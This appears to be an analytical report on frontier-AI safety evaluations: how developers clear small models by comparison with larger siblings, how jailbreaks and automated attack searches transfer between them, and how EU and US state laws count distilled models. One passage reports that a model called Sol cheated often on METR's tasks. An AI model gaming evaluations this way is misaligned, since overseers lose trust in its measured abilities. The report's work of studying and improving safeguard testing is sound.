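The last three columns show the percentage of successes that the safeguards have to stop. A developer who will accept a 3.3% success rate needs no safeguards on Haiku, but one who will accept only 0.1% needs strong safeguards on all three models. So a large gap in ability doesn't by itself justify light safeguards on the small model, because the choice also depends on how much risk the developer will accept.

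The example treats all successes as equally harmful, although Haiku's 3.3% probably consists of the easiest challenges, while the 3.4% left to Opus could include some of the hardest. It also applies the 95% equally to every attacker, but safeguards might stop nearly all amateurs and fail almost completely against someone who has found a good jailbreak. That person would succeed on close to 67.6% of the challenges with Opus and still only 3.3% with Haiku, which strengthens the case for concentrating safeguards on the large model.

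Another problem is that the ability gap depends on the task. Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026) tests whether models can find and patch security bugs. In its November ranking, Haiku 5.5 scored 75.5%, and Opus 5.5, running under Anthropic's program for verified security professionals, scored 74.6%. The top nine models scored within six points of one another, so the test may be too easy to separate them. Patching is also defensive work, but finding a bug is often the first step in exploiting it, and Haiku may help an attacker with that step as much as Opus would. A developer who based safeguards only on the multi-stage challenges would miss this possibility.

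OpenAI, by contrast, rated all three GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity. Anthropic's approach allows finer distinctions between models, but it requires more confidence in the measurements of each model's ability.

### Low prices and better tools

A cheaper model lets an attacker try more often. Haiku 5.5 costs about 75% less to run than Haiku 4.5 on average, according to The Free Press Journal, so the same budget buys about four times as much work. People with free accounts can also use the model in Anthropic's app, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*.

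If every attempt at a hacking challenge had an independent 3.3% chance of success, 34 attempts would give a 68% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt by Opus without safeguards. But real attempts aren't independent. A model that succeeds 3.3% of the time may always solve the same few challenges and never solve the rest, so repeated attempts wouldn't help. The older results partly support this, since Haiku 4.5 failed 17 of 32 hacking challenges even with 30 attempts at each. Repeated attempts on a live target would also be easier to notice.

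The low price matters most for harms that depend on volume, such as mass fraud. The computer-use test included abuse at scale and collecting people's data without permission. Haiku refused more of the tasks than the other Claude models tested, but still failed to refuse about one in six. The principle of proportion doesn't justify lighter safeguards on Haiku for these harms, because the small model's ability isn't what limits the attacker.

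Better tools can also raise a model's ability after the developer has chosen the safeguards. Haiku 5.5 is the first Haiku with an adjustable effort setting, which lets a user pay for more thinking. In Vals AI's test it used an average of 19.5 million tokens and almost 33 minutes per task, so its high score may be partly due to how long it worked. It cost $1.25 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored slightly higher for 13 cents.

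An attacker could also provide better software for running the model, or have a stronger model plan the work and use Haiku as a subagent. The 3.3% applies to Haiku in one setup, so a developer who relies on that figure should test the model at its highest effort with the best tools an attacker could plausibly get. The gpt-oss tests showed how much difference a web browser can make.

### When the small model catches up

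The greatest difficulty for the principle is how quickly small models improve. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* reports that Haiku 4.5 matched the coding performance of Sonnet 4, a state-of-the-art model five months earlier, at a third of the cost. Haiku 5.5 repeated the pattern in a more worrying area, exploiting software flaws. According to Help Net Security, it outperformed Sonnet 5, which was about three months old, on the ExploitGym test.

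Between the two versions, Haiku's score rose from 15.7% to 72.4% on a computer-use test and from 0% to 39.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to Anthropic's own figures, reported by the Free Press Journal. Sonnet 5.5, a larger model, scored 83.9% and 70.6%, so the new Haiku is much closer to it on the computer-use test than on Terminal-Bench.

In biology, the change was large enough to affect the safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that Haiku 4.5 didn't need Level 3 because the model didn't seem able to give people with basic training significant help with biological weapons. A year later, it treated Haiku 5.5 as capable of almost exactly that, so it added filters. If Anthropic had reused the old safeguards because the new model was also a Haiku, the safeguards would have been too weak by its own standard.

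The cybersecurity adjustment is harder to judge. Help Net Security describes Haiku 5.5's safeguards as somewhat less restrictive than those on Anthropic's other recent models, which presumably include Sonnet 5. If so, Haiku has lighter safeguards than a model it outperforms on ExploitGym. Anthropic may have given more weight to other tests, or Sonnet 5's safeguards may have been stricter than its ability required, since Anthropic designed them for more capable Opus models. Either way, the safeguards only roughly match the models' abilities.

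An older model doesn't need stronger safeguards merely because its successor is better. Haiku 4.5 can do roughly what it could do in 2025, apart from any gains from new tools. The developer does have to reconsider the successor's safeguards, and the change can be abrupt. If the next Haiku completed 46.1% of the multi-stage hacking challenges, as Sonnet 5.5 does now, its safeguards would have to stop 92.8% of its successes to bring the completion rate down to the 3.3% that Haiku 5.5 manages without safeguards. Anthropic would need those safeguards ready at the release, and a way to pay for them on a model that sells for a fraction of Sonnet's price.

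## GPT-5.6 and Gemini Flash: judging small models by their larger siblings

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have cleared small models partly by comparing them with larger ones. OpenAI did so with two members of the GPT-5.6 family, and Google with most of its recent Flash models, the faster and cheaper line in its Gemini family. Assessments that rely on a larger model are only as good as the evidence that the small model is weaker, and that evidence can be hard to get.

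### One rating for three models

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, sets two thresholds for dangerous ability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI rated Sol, Terra and Luna High in both cybersecurity and biology. It had never before rated the smaller members of a family High in any category.

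OpenAI based the High ratings on tests of all three models. In cybersecurity, all three passed the High threshold on 63 hacking challenges, which OpenAI had chosen because an older model rarely solved them. In biology, OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. It describes the biology rating as a precaution and says that studies with people in real laboratories might change it.

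OpenAI ran its main test for Critical capability in cybersecurity only on Sol. It gave Sol the source code of widely used, well-defended programs, including browsers, and let it pursue many lines of investigation in campaigns lasting days. A separate system checked whether the flaws Sol reported were real. Sol found credible flaws and sometimes gained partial control of a program, but never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below Critical, and applied the same conclusion to Terra and Luna because they are smaller and did worse on substitute tests such as the hacking challenges.

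| Test | Models covered |
|---|---|
| Four biology tests for the High level | Sol, Terra, Luna |
| Hacking challenges and four public tests of finding or exploiting flaws | Sol, Terra, Luna |
| Refusal of dangerous biology requests | Sol, Terra, Luna |
| Resistance to prompt injection | Sol, Terra, Luna |
| Ability to control its own written reasoning | Sol, Terra |
| Long search for exploitable flaws in real software | Sol |
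| Simulated use, based on past ChatGPT conversations | Sol |
| Best automated jailbreak, measured on cybersecurity tasks | Sol |
| Outside tests of dangerous abilities | Sol |
| Outside tests for deception and sabotage | Sol |

The outside testers included SecureBio in biology, the security company Irregular in hacking, and the UK AI Security Institute in several areas. Their work on Sol is valuable, but it doesn't independently verify how far the smaller models lag behind Sol.

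OpenAI says it adapted the safeguards to each model's abilities. Sol, Terra and Luna all have the layers described earlier, including two-stage screening of conversations, except that Luna lacks the detectors of internal activity. On Sol and Terra, these detectors also help determine which conversations get a closer review, and a separate check must confirm the harm before OpenAI blocks an answer.

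On a set of difficult examples, the screening system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. OpenAI gives one set of figures for the whole family, so it is unclear how much protection Luna loses by lacking the detectors.

OpenAI reassessed Sol and Luna when it updated them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes the new versions, which the company released in ChatGPT on August 6. OpenAI gave both the same ratings as before and kept the same safeguards. The July versions stayed in use in Codex, so two different models called Sol were available at the same time, and anyone relying on a test of Sol needed to know which one it covered.

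### When a smaller model is safely below the threshold

An inherited assessment may claim that a small model lacks a dangerous ability, or that it is as hard to misuse as its larger sibling. These claims need different evidence. For ability, suppose the large model scores $A$ in some domain, the threshold is $T$, and the small model could beat the large one by at most $d$. The small model is below the threshold if

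$$A+d<T.$$

If the small model is never better in that domain, $d$ is zero or less and the large model's result is enough. Otherwise the conclusion depends on how far the large model is from the threshold. In one of OpenAI's tests for Critical ability in biology, a model predicts how well variants of a virus shell will assemble. Sol scored 0.529, and OpenAI's provisional threshold is 0.600. A sibling that beat Sol by less than 0.071 would still be below the threshold.

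Another biology test has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how needed to create a biological threat. Terra scored 84.1%, the highest of the three GPT-5.6 models, which suggests that a smaller model can outperform a larger sibling. Its score was above the expert baseline of 80% but below GPT-5.5's. OpenAI cautions that the difference from GPT-5.5 could be noise on a test that the models have nearly mastered.

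The same caution applies to the comparison between Terra and Sol. For a score of 84.1% on 60 questions, the standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.841\times0.159}{60}}=4.7\text{ percentage points}.$$

If the errors in two such scores were independent, the models would have to differ by about 13 points for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The required gap is probably smaller because both models answered the same questions, but a lead of a few points would still be weak evidence of a real difference.

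OpenAI also counted refusals and partial refusals as correct answers, to avoid underestimating what the models know. This raised GPT-5.4's score from 65% to 83.8%. A model can therefore come first by refusing more questions, so Terra's 84.1% doesn't show that it knows more than Sol.

Even if Terra knows slightly more, OpenAI's ratings wouldn't change. Both models are already rated High, this test doesn't measure Critical ability, and Sol scored best of the three models on the other three biology tests for High. The result is more useful as a warning that developers can't use a test to show that one sibling is weaker if the test is too easy or too short to rank the two.

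The evidence is better in cybersecurity. Sol solved 96.7% of the hacking challenges, so that test can't show how far ahead it is. The models ranked in the same order on ExploitGym, a harder test in which they must turn 869 known flaws into working exploits. Luna performed at about the level of GPT-5.4 and Terra at about the level of GPT-5.5, with Sol ahead of both.

Judging Terra and Luna by Sol's results assumes that OpenAI came close to measuring the best Sol can do. OpenAI acknowledges that its tests give only a lower bound on Sol's ability, since better tools or further training might reveal more, so the results don't set an upper bound on Terra's. The problem was worse in an outside test by METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own. Sol cheated so often that METR didn't consider the result a robust measure of its abilities, so that score can't serve as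 an upper bound for Terra or Luna. METR still judged from other evidence that Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research.

The other assumption is that the models get similar resources. OpenAI compares them on ExploitGym by how much text they produce within fixed time limits, but Luna is so much cheaper than Sol that the same money buys far more attempts. The price difference probably doesn't matter for the Critical rating, because OpenAI found that Sol's main difficulty in the long search was judging which leads deserved more work. Running a less capable model many more times is unlikely to solve that.

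The inference also works only while the large model is below the threshold. If the large model reaches Critical, the developer can't tell from its score whether the smaller siblings have reached it too.

### From Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash

Google planned to publish detailed safety information mainly in one technical report per model family, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). An AI governance expert quoted by Fortune worried that Google might publish no separate results for versions adapted to coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. Fortune also reported that OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI didn't consider it a frontier model.

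Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) assesses Flash using test results from Gemini 3 Pro, because Google built Flash from Pro and Flash was less capable. Pro had reached none of Google's critical capability levels, which are levels of ability at which a model could create a heightened risk of severe harm if Google took no precautions.

The comparison became harder to defend as Flash improved. The table shows how old each reference model's card was, based on the dates in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

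| New model | Date of card | Model whose tests Google relied on | Age of that model's card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 17, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 29 days |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 19, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 days |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 21, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 152 days |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 21, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 152 days |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13, 2026 | None; Google tested it directly | – |
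| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2, 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20 days |

By May, the small model was ahead of the larger one on some tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that Flash scored 76.2% on Terminal-bench, a programming test, compared with 70.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Flash also led on computer use and on jobs that require several tools, while Pro still led on academic questions and abstract puzzles. Google's description of Pro as its most generally capable model was reasonable given these results, but the more generally capable model isn't necessarily better at hacking.

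Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) covers an even cheaper model, which Google designed for high-volume work such as translation. The model matched Pro's earlier score of 54.2% on one programming test and was rated 1140 for knowledge work, compared with Pro's 965. It scored far lower on Terminal-bench, with 54.0% to Pro's 73.8%. Relying on the inherited assessment still looks fairly safe for this model in cybersecurity, although Google mentions no extra testing there.

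The weakest comparison is in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). Google again calls Gemini 3.1 Pro its most generally capable model, but 3.6 Flash beat it on every benchmark in the model card. On a test of long software projects, Flash scored 49% and Pro 12%. The card leaves out the academic questions and abstract puzzles on which the previous Flash had trailed, so Pro may still have some advantages.

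Google argued that Flash's gains in coding and agent work were not material gains in the areas its safety framework covers. One of those areas is AI research and development, and on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, Flash scored 63.9% and Pro 42.6%. OpenAI uses a revised version of MLE-Bench as one of its tests for AI self-improvement. Flash's 21-point lead is a good reason to test it directly, though it doesn't mean that Flash can automate research.

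Google did test 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash further in cybersecurity, so it wasn't relying on Pro's results alone there. It ran these tests because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached an alert threshold, a warning level that Google sets below the critical one. Both Flash models stayed below the critical level.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) then reported a full assessment of a Flash model, 23 days after the card for 3.6 Flash. The new model reached the alert thresholds in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but no critical level. In tests of two weapons scenarios, some experts got accurate and usable information from it about every stage. Google judged it to be below the critical level because average scores were modest and experts had to steer it to get some of the details.

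This result supports Google's earlier conclusion about 3.6 Flash. Google built 3.7 Flash by improving that model, so if 3.7 Flash was below the critical levels, 3.6 Flash almost certainly was too. But 3.6 Flash may have been near or above the alert threshold for weapons. It scored only about six points lower than 3.7 Flash on each of two biology tests, and in the card for 3.6 Flash, Google mentions extra safety testing only in cybersecurity. An alert would have prompted Google to look more closely before the release.

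Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) again relies on an earlier model's assessment, this time 3.7 Flash's. 3.7 Flash is a better reference than an older Pro model because it is recent, closely related and fully tested. Google found no material gains in the areas its framework covers.

A specialized small model is harder to judge by its larger siblings. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports that the Cyber version produced 2.6 times more correct patches for Chrome flaws than the best commercial models, which are much larger. In less than two hours, the Cyber version also found a critical flaw that would usually take months of research to find. These are Google's own figures and mostly concern defense, but they show that specialized training can put a small model ahead of large ones in one domain.

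The reference models keep changing. Google has since published a card for a new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, so it may again be able to judge the next Flash by a recent large model, as it did with Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's GPT-6 generation also has several tiers. OpenAI can't assume that the order it measured among Sol, Terra and Luna in July still holds, because the order may change with each generation.

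### Resistance to attack has to be measured

A less capable model isn't necessarily easier or harder to misuse. OpenAI tested all three GPT-5.6 models on biology requests without the outside screening. On the most severe requests, Sol avoided unsafe answers 94.3% of the time, Terra 95.0% and Luna 94.6%. On requests with both legitimate and dangerous uses, Sol and Terra scored 91.1% and Luna 92.6%. Luna, the smallest model, did at least as well as Sol, the largest, on both tests. On the most severe requests, all three did slightly worse than their predecessor, GPT-5.5, which scored 95.8%.

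The August versions of Sol and Luna were also hard to rank. In OpenAI's tests of eight kinds of disallowed content, Sol did better on four and Luna on the other four. The largest gap was on gore, where Luna avoided unsafe answers 86.5% of the time and Sol 76.5%. OpenAI built these tests from difficult cases, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use. A developer who used Sol's results to judge Luna would have overestimated Luna's safety in four categories and underestimated it in the rest.

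Evidence about a shared classifier from tests on one sibling can still apply to another, as it did with the modified Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. But Sol's detectors of internal activity might stop an attack that would succeed on Luna, and only testing Luna with its own safeguards would show this.

Resistance can also change between closely related versions while ability stays much the same. On Google's automated multilingual safety test, the violation rate rose by 5.4 percentage points from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. Google DeepMind calls this a slight regression and reports that nearly all the apparent violations it reviewed by hand were false alarms or not serious. But the inherited assessment of dangerous ability couldn't have revealed the change, which Google found by running the safety test again.

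### What the frameworks require

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, though low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, may be exempt. A later version needs another only if it has meaningful new abilities or material performance gains that Google believes could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. To decide, Google looks at the model's origin, size, types of input and general test scores, and may also run shorter versions of its safety tests. The framework allows such a check for models that aren't at the frontier but doesn't require it.

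Under an earlier version of the framework, Google DeepMind intended to test its "most powerful frontier models regularly." The current version has a clearer rule for updates. To guard against gradual change, Google compares a new model with the last one that had a full assessment, rather than the last one it released. If five releases in a row each improve by 10%, no single step may look important, but a comparison with the last fully tested model would reveal the total improvement of 61%.

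The rule's weakness is that Google decides which gains are material. The framework doesn't say how large a material gain is, and Google judged that 3.6 Flash's large lead over Pro in machine-learning engineering didn't require a full assessment. An alert threshold is supposed to leave a safety margin, so that Google is warned before a model reaches a critical level between full assessments, but Flash models improve quickly enough to use up much of that margin. Because 3.7 Flash had already reached two alert thresholds, even a modest later gain in those areas deserves a direct test.

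OpenAI rated each GPT-5.6 model in each category of its framework according to the model's ability, so small models weren't exempt. But it didn't run every test on every model, and for the most expensive test it applied the larger model's result to Terra and Luna. OpenAI's approach goes further than Google's for Gemini 3.6 Flash, because OpenAI ran several dangerous-ability tests on all three models and published how they ranked. Google's framework is more explicit about when an update needs a new assessment.

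### A test plan for the whole family

A developer could check the assumptions behind inheritance without running the full tests on every member of a family. It would first run automated ability tests on every member, with refusals removed and at the highest effort setting, to find the strongest one in each domain. That might be the flagship in hacking and a specialized small model in biology. The developer would then run the full tests for each domain on its strongest member, including work by experts and long searches like the one OpenAI ran on Sol. If two members scored too close together to rank, both would need the full tests in that domain.

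The developer would also test each model in the family with attacks designed for it, keeping the safeguards that customers encounter in place. Using the same harmful requests on every model would show how often at least one complies. The developer would then try the attacks that succeeded on each model against the others. To find out whether attacks transfer more easily between siblings, it would also need to try attacks developed on an unrelated model of similar strength.

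The plan would include jobs split between two sibling models, as in the pairing experiments. The developer would repeat each job with a good open-weight model in place of the weaker sibling, to see whether the sibling adds anything over the open-weight model.

When the developer added a model to the family, it would test that model alone and with the existing models. It would also retest the affected models after a major change to safeguards, tools or price. It could keep using an old result as long as nothing the result depended on had changed.

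The cost depends on the number of models $n$ and the number of domains $D$. Let $F$ be the cost of full ability tests in one domain, $a$ the cost of automated ability tests on one model, and $r$ the cost of attacking one model thoroughly. Replaying one model's attacks on another costs $t$, and testing a pair of models together costs $c$. If one model clearly leads in each domain, the total is

$$DF+n(a+r)+n(n-1)t+\frac{n(n-1)}{2}c.$$

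The table applies this to three models and three domains, using invented costs of $F=20$, $a=1$, $r=10$, $t=0.5$ and $c=2$. The cheaper plan spends 3 units attacking each smaller sibling and replays only the flagship's successful attacks.

| Part of the evaluation | Mainly the flagship | Cheaper family plan | Full family plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ability tests | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Automated ability tests | 3 | 3 | 3 |
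| Attacks on each model | 10 | 16 | 30 |
| Replayed attacks | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Pairs working together | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 73 | 80 | 102 |

The full plan takes 40% more units than testing mainly the flagship, but less than half of the 222 needed to run every test on every model. Adding a fourth sibling later would take 20 more units, plus 20 for each domain in which it took the lead. In a family of ten, the tests on pairs of models (replayed attacks and joint tasks) would take 135 units, more than the 110 for testing all ten individually. A developer could reduce this by testing only the pairs that seem most dangerous, such as the most capable model and the one that refuses least.

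Thoroughly attacking every model in the family would be the largest source of extra work. OpenAI's automated search for general-purpose jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. Four private organizations also spent over a month attacking the safeguards. Repeating this for Terra and Luna would occupy much of the time of a few skilled testers, who might find more serious problems by continuing to work on Sol.

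That is a good argument for the cheaper plan, which costs about 10% more than testing mainly the flagship. The plan's main weakness is that replayed attacks can't reveal a jailbreak that works only on the small sibling, and a short search may miss it too. The experiments on identically trained models suggest that such jailbreaks are common. The cheaper plan therefore makes most sense for a sibling that is far below every capability threshold. Luna should get the full plan because OpenAI rates it High in two areas. So should a model like Gemini 3.6 Flash, which has overtaken the model whose results it inherits.

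## How the EU code and American state laws count small models

The European Union and three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. These laws single out individual models rather than regulating model families as such, mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A law may therefore apply to a small model directly, only through a larger model in the same family, or not at all.

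For an ordinary language model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, a common estimate of training compute is

$$C=6ND.$$

By this estimate, training a model the size of Muse Glimmer (30 billion parameters) on 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba used for Qwen 3, would take about $6.5\times10^{24}$ operations.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally belongs in the lower tier if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk." Their developers must also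 evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

Article 51 of the Act puts a model in the upper tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes this for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations in total. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. But the developer of such a model does not have to notify the Commission, so someone else has to identify the model first.

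A developer whose model crosses the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission. It can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, for example by submitting benchmark results. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason. This argument might work for a small model that trained on an enormous amount of data but is still far behind its family's flagship.

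### When two siblings are one model

A small sibling has to cross the threshold by itself only if it counts as a separate model. The European Commission concedes that distillation, quantization and similar techniques make the boundaries of a model hard to draw, so it defines a model broadly. Under its definition, a model begins with its large pretraining run and legally remains the same model whatever the developer later does to it, including quantizing or pruning it.

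A distilled student is harder to classify. It seems to be part of the flagship if it starts from the flagship's pruned parameters. If it has its own large pretraining run, it looks like a new model, though the guidelines don't give a clear rule for this case. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The classification matters a great deal under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only upper-tier models. For risk assessment, the chapter defines the "model" as all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced version, versions with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions. A cheap, popular and lightly protected version therefore belongs in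 the flagship's assessment. Of these laws, this comes closest to evaluating a family as a whole, but it doesn't cover separate models in the same family.

When another company modifies a model, the guidelines generally make that company responsible for the modified version only if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. People who strip the refusals from an open model in minutes use far less than that. For upper-tier models, the Code requires the original developer to anticipate such changes, because its safeguards must be robust enough against retraining for the way it releases the model.

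### The "similarly safe or safer" rule

Under the Code, a developer has less to do for a small sibling that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a model it has already dealt with, even if the sibling is a separate model in the upper tier. The developer applies this rule to one kind of risk at a time, so a small model might qualify for lighter treatment on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

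The developer first needs a safe reference model. An appendix to the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, sets out the requirements. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 or have passed a full risk assessment. In the second case, the developer must also have sent a report on it to the AI Office, the EU body that implements these rules. The developer must know the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards well, and the Code presumes this if the developer built the model. There must also be no other good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

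The developer then compares the small model with the reference. The small model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the small model could cause the harm.
2. The small model scores no higher than the reference on short, up-to-date tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk.
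3. The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would foreseeably make the small model materially riskier, and has no other reason to think it is.

It also has to leave a wide enough safety margin for errors in the tests and gaps in its knowledge.

The second condition is fairly strict. Google would have had trouble using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the reference for Gemini 3.6 Flash, because Flash beat it on every benchmark in the model card. The third condition is weaker because it concerns *known* differences. A developer that gives a small model visibly lighter safeguards has to consider whether they raise the risk. But if two models in the same family have nominally the same safeguards and one is much easier to jailbreak, the short ability tests won't reveal the difference, and the developer may not know about it.

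The rule removes some duties and leaves others in place.

| Duty for an upper-tier model | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|
| Have independent outside experts evaluate it | Not required for that risk |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for that risk |
| Update the report to the AI Office every six months, if it is among the developer's most capable models | Not required if the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified |
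| Publish a summary of that report, where this is needed to assess or reduce risk | Not required |
| Evaluate the model internally and report to the AI Office before release | Still required, with a justification for using the rule |
| Report serious incidents | Still required |

In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker calls the clause "pretty broad ranging" and one of the reasons the Code is so focused on the frontier. A small sibling mainly loses outside scrutiny. This is reasonable if the siblings differ only in ability, since outside experts can spend their time on the flagship, but less so if the small model might have its own weak spots, because outsiders are often the ones who find them.

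If the reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable, the developer has six months to find another reference or do everything it skipped. That is a long time in this market, where Google published cards for six Flash models in less than nine months. In the meantime, the Code separately requires the developer to update a model's report within a reasonable time if the argument for the model's safety no longer holds. If the developer deliberately changes the small model in a way that undermines the argument, it has to finish a new assessment before releasing the change.

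The Code also exempts a developer from its security requirements against theft for any model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This makes sense for direct misuse, since a thief could download something better. However, the exemption does not account for the possibility that a closed sibling's stolen parameters could help someone attack the flagship. Judging by the transfer experiments, this is probably a minor gap.

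### New York's distillation clause

New York's RAISE Act originally covered some distilled models explicitly. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a frontier model as one whose training took more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the definition also included models distilled from these models if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing.

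The clause was evidently meant to cover small models that get their abilities from a large one. Such a model could be nearly as dangerous as its teacher while staying far below the training-compute threshold. In practice the clause would have applied mainly to small models distilled from the same developer's larger ones, because the Act covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that had spent $6 million distilling another company's flagship model, and had trained nothing else, would have been exempt.

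Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendments to the RAISE Act removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million threshold from the definition of a frontier model. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. A National Law Review article that lists distilled models as covered predates the amendments and is no longer correct on that point.

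Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments addressed this by aligning New York's law with California's. She objected to the bill in general, so we can't tell from her objection whether she thought distilled models were harmless or just wanted the two states to have the same rules.

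### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, also sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

Under this way of counting, a pruned model and a distilled model from the same family could apparently have a different legal status even if they have the same size and abilities. A pruned model's total includes the training run of the flagship it was made from, so that total is at least as high as the flagship's, and the model would still be a frontier model. The total for a distilled model trained from scratch includes only its own, much smaller run.

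Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties for developers: publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency services office, and report critical safety incidents. Only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a framework. A distilled student below the frontier-model threshold doesn't need its own release report.

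The developer still has duties because of its flagship, and these may affect the student indirectly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law is about catastrophic risks from frontier models, such as expert-level help with biological weapons or a contribution to dozens of deaths. An attacker might give the difficult parts of a project to the flagship and the openly harmful parts to the student. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill describes an exclusion for harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, but only if the frontier model didn't materially contribute. If the flagship's help was material, its developer should have considered this risk. The law doesn't cover harm that the student causes without the flagship.

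According to the same analysis, developers also don't have to count information that is already public in a similar form, but the public source can't be another foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't use this exclusion just because a rival's model gives the same answer. This partly answers the objection that every release looks harmless when developers compare it with what other companies already sell, though only for frontier models.

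A developer can also choose to include small models in its framework, much as OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models under its own policy. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires a large developer to implement its framework as well as publish it, so a promise to test small models might become a legal obligation. Because the promise is voluntary, that prospect may discourage developers from making it.

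SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, would also have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least $3\times10^{25}$ operations, according to another State Assembly committee analysis. Most small student models would have been below that threshold too, and the clause applied to fine-tuning, not distillation.

Illinois has largely followed California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that SB 315 uses California's thresholds of $10^{26}$ operations and $500 million in revenue, and defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way. SB 315 takes effect on the same day as New York's law. The main difference is that Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law wouldn't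 require a separate audit for a distilled sibling below the compute threshold.

### One distilled model under each law

In a hypothetical example, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue trains a flagship with one trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens. This takes $3\times10^{26}$ operations, so the flagship is above every threshold. The developer then distills the flagship into a student with 25 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 20 trillion tokens. Training the student takes $3\times10^{24}$ operations, one hundredth as many.

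The table compares this student with a small model that the developer makes by pruning the same flagship.

| Law | Distilled student | Pruned flagship |
|---|---|---|
| EU, lower tier | Covered | Covered as part of the flagship |
| EU, upper tier | Not presumed to be covered, but the Commission could designate it | Covered as part of the flagship |
| New York, as first signed | Covered only if the distillation cost more than $5 million | Probably covered |
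| New York, as amended | Not covered | Probably covered |
| California | Not covered | Probably covered |
| Illinois | Not covered | Probably covered |

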